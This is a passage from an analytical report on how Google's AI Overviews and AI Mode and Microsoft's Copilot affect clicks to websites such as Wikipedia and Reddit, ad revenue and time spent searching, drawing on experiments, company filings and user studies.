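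Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the 5% loss amounted to about 100 million fewer visits a month from search engines to English Wikipedia. Wikipedia carries no ads, but they calculate that an ad-funded site would have lost between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from a fall of that size. They count only the first page a reader opens, so the total loss is larger if those readers would have gone on to open other articles.

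Google generally objects to such findings by arguing that Overviews complement websites, because they make searching easier, encourage more searches and link people to useful pages. Wikipedia's count of search visits should already reflect these benefits, and it still fell relative to the other languages. But Wikipedia is a single site, and other sites could have gained the visits it lost, so the drop doesn't contradict Google's wider claim that its total clicks to websites are stable and of better quality.

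### A gain for Reddit

Google says in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that people increasingly seek out forums, videos and first-hand accounts, and that sites offering these generally see more traffic. Zhang, Cui and Zhang tested the effect of Overviews on Reddit, the best-known forum site, which is divided into communities by subject.

Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but doesn't allow Overviews to cite them, so the researchers used them as a comparison group. They followed 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and treated 15 August 2024, when Overviews expanded to six more countries, as the starting date.

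Comments in general communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult communities, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. These increases are similar, so the growth in comments came mainly from more people taking part. The largest communities gained about 10% more comments, while those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers gained 56%. Overviews may have helped people find communities they would not otherwise have come across.

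These figures measure activity on Reddit, not referral traffic. Most people who follow a link to a forum read without writing anything, so visits could have risen by more or less than 12%, or the mix of visitors could have shifted towards people who like to comment.

The adult communities are also a less similar comparison group than the German version of a Wikipedia article. Before the starting date, general communities averaged 105 comments a day and adult communities 32. Afterwards, general communities gained 9.2 comments a day and adult communities lost 3.4. The 12% estimate combines the two changes (9.2 + 3.4 = 12.6 comments, divided by 105). More than a quarter of it comes from the decline in adult communities, which could have had another cause, such as new rules on adult content. Overviews had also been running in the United States for three months before the starting date, which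 would tend to make the estimate too low.

Zhang, Cui and Zhang used a language model to sort communities by whether a person could get most of the value from just reading the posts. Communities where discussion mattered more, such as those that offer personal advice, gained 17.6 comments a day, while the more factual ones gained 7.7. A summary can supply a fact, but it is a poor substitute for many people's accounts of an experience such as living in Paris.

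The additional gain for discussion-based communities largely disappeared after AI Mode launched worldwide in August 2025. The additional gain in comments turned slightly negative, and the additional gain in the number of people commenting fell by 59%. People may have started asking AI Mode the follow-up questions they would once have taken to Reddit. If so, sites that benefit from Overviews may lose that benefit as conversational search grows.

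### Publishers' and agencies' figures

Some publishers have reported much larger losses than Wikipedia's. Business Insider's organic search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

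These losses are serious for the companies, but they are weak evidence of the effect of Overviews. Two of the three years in Business Insider's figure had passed before Overviews launched. Google also changed its ranking during that time, ChatGPT appeared, and readers' interests changed. Publishers with large losses are also more likely to make the news than those whose traffic held steady.

Marketing agencies track click-through rates instead of total visits. Seer Interactive has published rates for its clients' organic results on queries with and without an Overview. The table's figures come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) and Seer Interactive (2026).

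| | January 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an Overview | 3.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Queries without one | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

In Seer's data for January 2025, people clicked more often on queries with an Overview than on queries without one. By December they clicked 59% less often on queries with an Overview, and two months later 37% less often. The effect of an Overview on a given search is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. Google keeps changing which queries get Overviews, so each comparison covers different queries. If Google adds Overviews to queries that rarely led to clicks, the click rate falls for queries with Overviews and rises for those without, even if nobody's behavior changes. Seer's figures have also changed between reports. Search Engine Roundtable noted that the rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in one version and 1.8% in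 a later one.

The search software company Ahrefs estimated in December 2025 that Overviews reduced the click-through rate of the top organic result by 58%, according to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*. That is close to the loss of about half that Agarwal and Sen found for the first result when the Overview was at the top of the page. The Ahrefs figure applies only to the top result on pages with an Overview, so it doesn't mean that a typical site loses 58% of its visits.

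### A website that opted out

Since August 2026, website owners worldwide have been able to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving Google's ordinary results. Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, tried this on one site for 28 days. Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the site disappeared from AI answers within an hour and reappeared almost as quickly once it was opted back in.

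Google did not yet report clicks from AI answers separately, so Shepard estimated them by comparing total clicks with and without the opt-out. About 0.9% of the site's appearances in AI answers had led to a click, compared with about 0.4% of all its appearances in Google. AI answers made up about 10% of the appearances but 21% of the clicks.

Shepard also found that ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks when the site appeared in AI answers, and suggested that people trust a name more if they see it twice. The increase is doubtful because the site is small. It appeared in AI answers 500 to 1,000 times a day, which at a 0.9% click rate means only about 5 to 9 clicks a day. By the same figures, its ordinary results would have brought very roughly 650 clicks over the 28 days. A 2.3% change in that count is only 15 clicks, and chance alone would typically move it by about 25.

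Shepard's test measured the value of being cited when an Overview appears anyway, not the effect of Overviews themselves. Shepard confirmed to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, that the Overviews stayed on the page throughout. Only the site's links disappeared from them, whereas Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed the whole Overview.

Both results can apply to the same site. Suppose a page used to get 100 visits a month from searches that now have Overviews, and today gets 50 from its ordinary link and 10 from citations. The page has lost 40 visits because of Overviews, but it would lose another 10 if the site opted out. Each site has a reason to stay in, even if all of them would be better off without Overviews.

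### Google's click reports

Google has begun to publish some of the missing data. Search Console, its free tool for website owners, shows how often a site appears in search and how often people click through. In June 2026 Google added a report on AI features, but the report covered only impressions, the number of times a site's links appeared (Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026)). On 1 December Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

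Google said that 50% of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

The first outside checks were less favourable. Across ten sites, the click-through rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search (Southern, 2026, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*). Steven Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, found lower rates in AI features on most of the sites he checked, though these were not a representative sample (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*). Site owners who shared their figures online reported rates that were worse, the same or better (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*).

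Google's statement can be true even if most AI links attract fewer clicks, because it counts every site equally. Imagine one small site whose links appear 1,000 times in AI answers and one large site whose links appear 100,000 times. Both have a click-through rate of 1% in AI answers, but the small site's overall rate is 0.5% and the large site's is 3%. Half of the sites do better in AI answers, but the site that does worse accounts for 99% of the appearances.

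A site's overall click rate also depends on how often it appears far down the results, where few people click. A site that often appears there can easily have a higher click rate in AI answers than it has overall. Shepard's site, with an overall rate of 0.4%, may be an example.

The new data also can't show how many visits Overviews have prevented. In the example of the page that lost 40 visits, Search Console would report the 10 clicks from citations but not the 40 lost visits. Wilson-Beales makes the same point and adds that the 10 may include clicks on the box of news headlines that some Overviews contain. Google's help pages don't say whether those count as clicks from AI features.

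Wilson-Beales compared two periods and found that appearances in AI search features rose on every site he checked, while click-through rates fell on most. Total clicks can still rise if appearances grow enough to offset the lower rate. For example, if appearances grow by 50% and the rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, clicks rise by 5%.

### Why losses of 40% and 5% are compatible

Agarwal and Sen's loss of nearly 40% covers only searches with an Overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's 5% covers all of English Wikipedia's visits from search engines, most of which came from searches without one. A simple calculation puts the two on the same footing:

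**overall loss = share of clicks from people who could see Overviews × share of their searches with an Overview × loss on those searches**

In 2024, about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, and Google accounts for about 90% of searches, so roughly 36% of English Wikipedia's search visits came from people who could see Overviews from the start. How often those people saw one is uncertain, but Pew's 18% and the experiment's 42% give a reasonable range.

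| | Experiment | English Wikipedia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from people who could see Overviews | 100% | 36% |
| Their searches with an Overview | 42% | 18% to 42% |
| Loss on those searches | 38% | 38% |
| Expected overall loss | 16% | 2.5% to 5.7% |

An overall loss of about 5% at Wikipedia is therefore roughly what one would expect from the experiment. The calculation is crude because it leaves out English-speaking readers in the United Kingdom and India, who got Overviews in August 2024, and assumes that a Wikipedia link loses the same share of clicks as the average link.

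That assumption could be wrong for two reasons. People mostly reach Wikipedia when looking for information, and informational queries trigger Overviews more often and were the ones that lost clicks in the experiment, which would both make Wikipedia's loss larger. But Wikipedia is also one of the sites that Overviews cite most, so it may recover some visits through those links.

That recovery is probably small. In Pew's data, one in 100 visits to a page with a summary led to a click on any source. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources. If people clicked on all sources equally often, the three sites would get about 0.15 clicks per 100 visits between them.

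Citations in AI Overviews could matter more to Reddit than to Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit often doesn't rank near the top of the ordinary results, although Overviews often cite it. It therefore had less to lose when an Overview pushed those results down the page, and a citation gave it a place at the top. Wikipedia already had a prominent link, which the Overview pushed down while also answering the reader's question. Reddit's discussions are also harder to replace with a summary.

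The calculation also suggests that other causes account for much of the 55% fall in Business Insider's traffic. Even if every search that led to the site had shown an Overview, a 38% loss on each would not explain the whole fall. Top-ranked links can lose more than the average, but Overviews did not appear on every search.

AI Overviews have spread to more countries and more queries since 2024. If nearly all of English Wikipedia's readers on Google now see Overviews on 43% to 48% of searches, and the loss on each affected search is still 38%, the overall loss would be about 15%, three times the 2024 estimate.

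## What Google and Microsoft report about searches, ad clicks and revenue

Google and Microsoft have exact counts of searches and ad clicks that could replace many of the estimates from panels and website records, but they publish few of these counts. They discuss searches and organic clicks mostly in blog posts and calls with investors, where they choose what to mention and often give no number. Securities filings are more reliable, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but the filings mainly cover revenue and ad clicks.

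### The 10% rise in some searches

Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, wrote that AI Overviews were producing an "over 10% increase in usage of Google" for the types of query that show them, in large markets such as the United States and India. According to a footnote, Google compared a group of users who saw Overviews with a group who didn't, from September 2024 to the end of April 2025. It counted each group's searches only for queries that would show an Overview.

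The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than most company statements about search. But Reid does not say how many people took part, whether Google assigned them at random, or how large the margin of error was.

The claim also covers only some queries. At the rate of Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the claimed increase amounts to about 4 more searches for every 100 a person makes. But people who get used to Overviews may start typing "why are my tomato leaves turning yellow" instead of "tomato yellow leaves", and longer questions trigger Overviews more often. If all 4 extra searches are reworded versions of ones the person would have made anyway, the total stays at 100. Google could rule this out by publishing the difference in total searches between the two groups.

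Google doesn't explain in the footnote how it counted follow-up searches. It told Search Engine Land that people search more because they want to dig deeper (*Google AI Overviews expand to more users*). Some may instead have searched again because the first answer was unclear, as users did when Bing's results got worse.

The 10% claim fits Reid's court testimony that US queries had grown by 1.5% to 2% since Overviews arrived. In March 2025, 13% to 18% of US searches showed an Overview, according to the Semrush and Pew data, so a 10% rise in those searches would add 1.3% to 1.8% to the total. If the claim and the testimony are both right, and the additional searches did not replace others, US searches would have grown very little without Overviews. The match is only suggestive, because the 13% and 18% shares come from different samples and Overviews were less common in 2024.

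Two months after Reid's post, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, extended the claim worldwide and said the effect was still growing, according to Digiday. Such growth could mean that people gradually learn what Overviews are good for, much as they learn about ads.

In Search Engine Journal, search marketing analyst Kevin Indig checked Google's claim of an increase against Similarweb's estimates of visits to Google. Indig used Germany for comparison because Overviews did not launch there until March 2025. Visits grew faster in the United States than in Germany, which is consistent with Google's claim. But in the United Kingdom, which got Overviews in August 2024, visits were flat or falling. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of Overviews from other national differences, and a visit can include any number of searches.

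### Total searches and AI Mode

People make more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, according to Google (2025), or about 14 billion a day. Since then, the company has described growth mostly in words:

- In October 2025, it said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that AI Mode was adding to the total number of queries.
- In April 2026, Pichai said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that people were "coming back to Search more". On the same call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that queries were at an all-time high, according to PPC Land.
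- In October 2026, Pichai said that queries had grown at their fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

An all-time high is not very informative, because any growing service keeps setting records. Pichai's statement about the growth rate is more informative, but he gave no figure, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. The statement would be true whether growth had risen from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 15%. Pichai's remark about people coming back is closer to sessions per user, the measure Microsoft's researchers preferred, but he gave no number for that either.

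These statements compare one period with another, so they can't separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of population growth, new phones or changes to Chrome's address bar. It is also unclear what counts as a search in AI Mode. Pichai said AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and about one in five includes voice, images or documents. One long query can replace several short ones, which would reduce the count. Follow-up questions would raise the count if Google counts each one.

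Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026), meaning that they add to the total instead of replacing other searches. Suppose someone who used to make one search to choose a tent now asks AI Mode four questions in one conversation. If each question counts as a query, three of the four are incremental, even though the person is still only choosing a tent. The number of searches would not have risen if each conversation counted once.

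### Apple's count of Safari searches

In May 2025, Eddy Cue testified that searches in Safari had fallen. Investors took this as a sign that chatbots were replacing search, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day. Google replied the same day that total queries were still growing, including those from Apple's devices and platforms.

Both statements can be true, because Safari is only one way to search on an iPhone. People can also use the Google app or Chrome, speak a question, or point the camera at something. Suppose Safari searches fall from 100 to 98 while other Google searches on Apple devices rise from 40 to 46. Apple would see a 2% fall in Safari searches, even though Google's total from Apple devices rose nearly 3%, from 140 to 144.

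Neither Apple nor Google published its search counts, and both had an interest in how the court and investors saw the market. Google pays Apple a share of the revenue from Safari searches, and the court was deciding whether to ban those payments. Evidence that chatbots already threatened Google made it easier for Apple to argue that a ban was unnecessary. Google also wanted the court to see strong competition, but it had to reassure investors that people were not leaving its search engine.

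### Organic clicks and their quality

In August 2025, Reid said that total organic clicks were "relatively stable", but this claim had no comparison group. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Reid did not say how many searches led to a click.

Reid acknowledged some losses, saying that people who ask when the next full moon is may be satisfied with the answer on the page, and that changing tastes were moving traffic from some websites to others. Reid also argued that more searches and more links per page gave websites more chances to get clicks. But more links do not by themselves produce more clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the links inside Overviews recovered only a small part of the clicks that ordinary results lost.

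Google has also used two definitions of quality. In May 2025, it said that visitors from Overviews spent more time on websites than visitors from ordinary results. In August, it defined a "quality click" as one where the user didn't quickly return to the results. A visit where someone finds a phone number in five seconds and closes the browser meets only the second definition.

A rise in average quality would not show that websites gained anything. If 20 of every 100 clicks are quick returns and Overviews remove 10 of those, the share of quality clicks rises from 80% to about 89%, but the number of quality clicks stays at 80. Reid's claim that Google was sending "slightly more" quality clicks is stronger because it concerns the number, but it doesn't show how many there would have been without Overviews.

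By July 2026, Pichai was saying that AI features sent "billions of clicks to websites every week", according to PPC Land. Five trillion searches a year is about 96 billion a week, and if 45% of those show an Overview, about 43 billion do. In the experiment, links inside Overviews got about 3 clicks per 100 such searches, which would be 1.3 billion clicks a week worldwide, and AI Mode would add more. But Overviews also reduced organic clicks by 23 per 100 searches, even after counting the clicks on their own links, so websites would lose about 10 billion clicks a week. These totals are uncertain because people on phones and in other countries may behave differently from the American desktop users in the experiment, but AI features could send websites billions of clicks and still reduce their total clicks by several times as many.

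### What AI Overviews earn

In early 2025, Schindler told investors that AI Overviews earned money at "approximately the same rate" as ordinary search results. This could mean that the same query earns as much with an Overview as without one, which would be evidence about the effect of Overviews. It could also mean that pages with Overviews earn about as much as other pages, which would depend on which queries get Overviews. Schindler did not publish the comparison behind this claim.

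The claim also dates from when few commercial searches had Overviews. In March 2025, according to Semrush and Datos, only about a tenth of the queries with an Overview were commercial or transactional. The other queries had little ad revenue to lose, so similar earnings on them show little about what happens when a summary appears above an expensive ad.

Google's later statements have been less specific. In February 2026, Schindler said the new ad positions were additional and reached queries "previously challenging to monetize", according to Search Engine Journal. In July 2026, as Overviews spread to more commercial queries, Schindler called their earnings "encouraging", according to PPC Land. "Encouraging" could describe earnings above, equal to or somewhat below those of ordinary results.

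In an interview reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI Overviews*, Reid said that some queries may get fewer ad clicks but that people search more, which keeps ad revenue "relatively stable". Reid also argued that an AI answer doesn't remove the need to buy something, since someone who reads a summary about running shoes still has to get the shoes from a shop.

This works only if advertisers want the additional searches. If ad clicks per search fall by 5%, searches must rise by about 5.3% to make up for it, and the new searches must lead to ad clicks as often as the old ones.

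### Revenue, ad clicks and prices in the filings

The table shows Alphabet's revenue from "Google Search & other". The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Search Engine Journal, and the figure for the latest quarter comes from Xinhua.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.7 billion | 10% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% |
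| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

Revenue for the four quarters of 2025 adds up to about $225 billion, or 4.5 cents per search if there were 5 trillion searches. That is the same as for the imaginary search engine in the first section. The true figure is lower, because Google counted more than 5 trillion searches and the revenue includes ads in some of its other products.

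Revenue figures alone do not show whether people click on more ads. Suppose a search engine sells 100 million ad clicks at an average of $2.00 and earns $200 million. A year later it sells the same number at an average of $2.24 and earns $224 million. Its revenue has grown by 12%, the same rate as Google's in the third quarter of 2026, but only because the average price per click rose.

Google's growth had a different make-up. Alphabet's quarterly filing gives the change in paid clicks, its term for ad clicks, and in the average cost per click. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports these figures:

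| Change over one year | Q3 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | +8% | +11% |
| Cost per click | +4% | +4% |
| Revenue implied by the two | +12.3% | +15.4% |

The last row multiplies the first two (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123) and agrees closely with the revenue Google reported. About two-thirds of the growth in the third quarter therefore came from more ad clicks and a third from higher prices.

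According to the filing, paid clicks grew by 11% over the nine months but only 8% in the last three, so they must have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. The price per click rose by 4% over both the nine months and the last three, so revenue growth slowed because ad clicks grew more slowly.

These figures suggest that AI answers have not caused a collapse in Google's ad clicks, but they can't show whether clicks would have grown faster without AI answers. Google has also been putting ads on more searches. Its AI Max tool matches advertisers with queries they had not chosen, and Schindler said it had opened up "billions of net-new queries", according to AdExchanger. If AI Overviews reduced ad clicks on some pages while AI Max added them on others, the total could still rise.

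Alphabet's paid clicks also include clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so growth in Maps could hide a fall on search results pages. The filing combines all countries and does not separate commercial from informational queries.

The average cost per click can change even if advertisers pay the same price for each click as before. Suppose 50 clicks cost $1 each and 50 cost $3, an average of $2. If an AI answer removes 20 of the $1 clicks, the remaining 80 cost $180, an average of $2.25. The average has risen by 12.5%, although revenue has fallen from $200 to $180. Exchange rates also affect Alphabet's average, since the company reports in dollars but sells many clicks in other currencies.

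The same filing covers ads that Google places on partners' websites and apps. The number of times these ads appeared (impressions) fell by 14% in the third quarter, and the price per impression rose by 14%. Impressions would fall if fewer people visited publishers' websites, but also if a publisher switched to another ad company. This business brought in about an eighth as much revenue as search. Google can therefore lose some ad revenue when an AI answer keeps a user from visiting a partner's website, as White's model suggests, but much less than it earns from search.

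### Lower earnings from AI Mode

The October 2026 results were the first in this series in which revenue growth slowed sharply while Google reported unusually fast growth in searches. Schindler named AI Mode's lower earnings as one cause, along with exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending. Google did not say how much less AI Mode earns per query. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12.6% the next day, cutting its market value by nearly $500 billion.

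Comparing the growth rates gives a rough idea of what happened per search. If searches grew by more than 8%, ad clicks per search fell. If they grew by more than 12%, revenue per search also fell. Google hasn't reported how much searches grew, so both declines are possible, although AI Mode's lower earnings would pull both averages down.

Schindler's statement that most AI Mode queries are incremental can be consistent with the slowdown. Queries that would not otherwise have taken place can't reduce ad revenue, but the minority that replace ordinary searches can if they earn less. Suppose 1,000 ordinary searches earn 4.5 cents each, or $45. Google then gets 100 AI Mode queries that earn 1 cent each, and 40 of them replace ordinary searches. Total revenue falls to $44.20.

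| | Ordinary searches | AI Mode queries | Total searches | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $45.00 |
| After | 960 | 100 | 1,060 | $44.20 |

Searches rise by 6%, and 60% of AI Mode queries are searches people would not otherwise have made, but revenue falls by nearly 2%. The loss would be larger if people mainly moved searches with expensive ads to AI Mode, and smaller if they moved questions that never had ads. Google also has to pay for the computing power behind all 100 answers.

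Schindler expects AI Mode's earnings to improve because many of its queries come from people who are just starting to decide what to buy. An ad could introduce them to a brand before they choose one. The October expansion of AI Mode ads to ten more countries came too late to affect third-quarter results.

Google accepted these lower earnings when it promoted AI Mode. The lifetime-value model predicts this choice for a company that fears losing users to chatbots, because matching a rival's fuller answers can be worthwhile even if each search earns less. The choice is harder to explain if Google cares only about revenue from the next search.

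### What advertisers see

Some advertisers report much worse results than Alphabet's totals show. Marshall Evans, who manages search ads for small businesses, told The New York Times that one client now spends $500 a month on them, down from $2,000 a month a year earlier, and has moved the money to Reddit and a streaming service. Landymore (2026) cites this in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* as an example of people no longer seeing or clicking on Google's ads. One client can't establish a general trend, and total ad clicks were still rising.

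Landymore also reports that search ads fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. That happened mainly because cloud computing revenue more than doubled, not because search ads shrank.

Seer Interactive, an agency that manages search marketing for clients, reported that the click-through rate for ads on informational queries with an Overview fell from about 20% in June 2024 to about 6% in September 2025. These are actual ad results, unlike the counts in an audit. But as with Seer's organic figures, Google kept changing which queries got Overviews, which makes the comparison over time less reliable. Seer also advises companies on AI search, so it benefits if they think they need help.

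Ad clicks can rise even when the click-through rate falls. An ad shown 1,000 times with a 10% click-through rate gets 100 clicks, while one shown 2,500 times with a 5% rate gets 125. AI Max and the extra ad positions in AI answers could produce this pattern across Google. The randomised experiment found no clear change in ad clicks, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

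### Microsoft's reports on Bing and Copilot

Microsoft had fewer searches than Google, so it had less to lose from AI answers and more to gain. When Microsoft launched an AI version of Bing in February 2023, it told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in $2 billion in revenue. Even if AI answers reduced ad clicks per search, Bing could still earn more by winning users from Google.

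A month later, Microsoft said that Bing had passed 100 million daily users and that people in the preview averaged about three chats per session. The number of users shows some interest in the new product, though the product was getting heavy publicity at the time. The chat figure has the same counting problem as before, since three chats could be one question with two clarifications or three separate questions.

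Microsoft's revenue from search and news ads, after payments to partners that send it traffic, grew by about 20% in the year to June 2025. Microsoft attributed this to more searches and more revenue per search. Both increased while Bing was adding AI answers, but Microsoft's Edge browser and deals with partners also brought in searches. The revenue figure also includes ads beside news articles.

In 2025, Microsoft also told advertisers that click-through rates were 73% higher for ads in Copilot, its AI assistant, than in ordinary search, and that customers' journeys to a purchase were 33% shorter. Microsoft sells these ads, and the comparison doesn't control for who is searching or what they ask. Someone who has described the laptop they want in three messages may be closer to buying than someone who types "laptops" into Bing. Copilot may also show ads only when it has a close match, which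 would raise the click-through rate without producing more ad clicks in total. To measure the effect of the format, Microsoft would have to randomly assign people with similar shopping tasks to Copilot or ordinary search, then compare their ad clicks and time until purchase.

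## Whether answers on the results page shorten searching

Microsoft's claim that Copilot shortens the journey to a purchase is unusual, because search companies publish little about how much time their users spend. Researchers who study this time use four different measures:

- time on the results page
- time on the websites that people open from it
- time to finish one task, from the first query until the person has an answer or gives up
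- total time spent searching in a week

AI answers can shorten each search but increase the total time a person spends searching. Suppose a person looks up 20 things a week, and each takes one minute on the results page and three minutes on websites. AI answers add half a minute on the results page but save two minutes on websites, so each lookup takes two and a half minutes instead of four. Because searching is now easier, the person looks up 36 things a week. Their weekly time on websites falls from 60 minutes to 36, but their time on the results page rises from 20 minutes to 54, so the total rises from 80 minutes to 90.

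| | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Results page, per task | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |
| Websites, per task | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Whole task | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Tasks per week | 20 | 36 |
| Total per week | 80 minutes | 90 minutes |

Each task takes 37.5% less time, but the weekly total rises by 10 minutes. The total would be unchanged at 32 tasks a week (80 / 2.5), 60% more than before.

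The extra 10 minutes are not necessarily a loss, because the person may have wanted to know 16 more things and now finds them worth looking up.

### Leaving without a click

Search engines showed weather forecasts, exchange rates and phone numbers on the results page long before generative AI. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a person who reads such an answer and leaves has searched successfully, though researchers usually treated a search without clicks as a failure. They defined good abandonment as a query where the results page meets the person's need without any clicking or rewording.

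Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, took 3,600 abandoned queries from its records for the United States, Japan and China in autumn 2008. A query counted as abandoned if no click or other query followed within 24 hours. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. Such a page could have answered "1 USD in GBP", for example, but not "how to ace an amazon phone interview".

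By this test, 19% to 32% of abandoned queries on computers, depending on the country, and 32% to 55% of those on phones could have been good abandonments. These are upper limits. The researchers checked the results pages Google returned for these possible good abandonments and found a full or partial answer for 56% of them on computers and 70% on phones. Averaged across the three countries, roughly one in seven abandoned queries on computers and one in three on phones may therefore have been good abandonments.

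*Leaving So Soon* (2012) investigated why people abandon searches, partly by questioning them at the moment they did so. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five cases had nothing to do with whether the person was satisfied. Pew's finding that people more often end their browsing after a page with an AI summary therefore doesn't establish that the summary satisfied them.

Li and colleagues' definition also leaves out many successful searches. If someone checks the weather and looks for a restaurant an hour later, the weather search does not count as abandoned, because another query followed within 24 hours.

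Chilton and Teevan, in *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, looked for other signs that an answer had been useful. They compared 15 types of answer, using more than 200 million Bing queries from 8 million people in one week of August 2010. When Bing showed a dictionary definition, people clicked on the answer 0.31 times as often as for the average answer type, and on the ordinary results 0.30 times as often. Chilton and Teevan concluded that the definition was taking clicks from the ordinary results. When Bing showed Twitter posts, people also rarely clicked on them, but they clicked on the ordinary results 1.67 times as often as average, so the posts were probably not what they wanted.

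Chilton and Teevan did not compare the same queries with and without an answer, so some of these differences could come from the queries. People who look up a word may need fewer clicks than people who look up a company, whatever the page shows.

They also suggested using repeat visits as a sign of value, since people who get nothing from an answer have little reason to trigger it again. Sessions with at least one dictionary answer had 2.64 on average, because people often look up several words at once. Someone doing this makes many searches and few clicks, but may still finish quickly.

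Those answers covered common needs. *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail* describes an attempt to extend them to thousands of rarer questions, such as the normal body temperature of a dog. In a study with 361 participants, the answers helped people meet their needs without clicking. Answers can therefore replace visits to websites, but this saves time only if reading the answer is quicker than the visit would have been.

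Li and colleagues cite an early eye-tracking study in which people finished informational tasks faster when each result came with a longer extract from the page.

### Timed tasks with AI answers

The first randomised comparison of AI answers with ordinary search for shopping decisions found that AI answers saved a lot of time. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people in the United States to make five choices, each between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary search tool built on Bing's results or a tool that used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to answer in prose.

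| | AI tool | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct choices, four routine tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choices, one hard task | 47% | 93% |

The difference in accuracy on the routine tasks is not statistically significant. For the hard task, Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately picked a car that the model often got wrong, because it tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Nobody who received the wrong figure searched again to check it, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

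Errors like this can cancel most of the time saved. If the hard task took as long as the average one, the AI group spent about 3.4 minutes for each correct choice (1.6 / 0.47) and the search group about 3.7 (3.4 / 0.93). In a second experiment, with 120 people who all used an AI tool, the researchers coloured numbers red when the model's confidence in them was low. More people then ran another query, which took extra time but raised accuracy on the hard task from 26% to between 53% and 58%.

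The task suited the AI tool, which could do the arithmetic as well as find the measurements. Participants also received a fixed payment with no bonus for correct choices, so they had a reason to finish quickly.

Spatharioti and colleagues' figures also show how a search engine and its users could both gain. People using the AI tool would have to do about 32% more tasks to make as many queries as before (2.5 / 1.9), and about 113% more to spend as much time searching (3.4 / 1.6). If the increase in tasks fell between 32% and 113%, the engine would get more searches while people spent less time searching.

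Later studies of students found smaller savings. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students who used only GPT finished a set of academic problems in about 19 minutes, compared with 24 for those who used only Google. Students who used both took 30 minutes and were the most accurate. In *Search in Transition* (2026), English test problems took students 24 minutes with AI tools, 31 with search engines and 35 with both. The AI tools saved a little over a fifth of the time in each study, but students who also checked the answers with a search engine took longer than those who only searched. If more careful students tended to use both tools, their care explains some of the extra time and accuracy.

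For open-ended choices, AI chat can take longer than ordinary search. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had 362 people in New York and New Jersey choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Participants had a reason to choose well, because one in 20 received a prize that could be a ticket to the event they had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use menus with a simple search box, an AI chat, or both.

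| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

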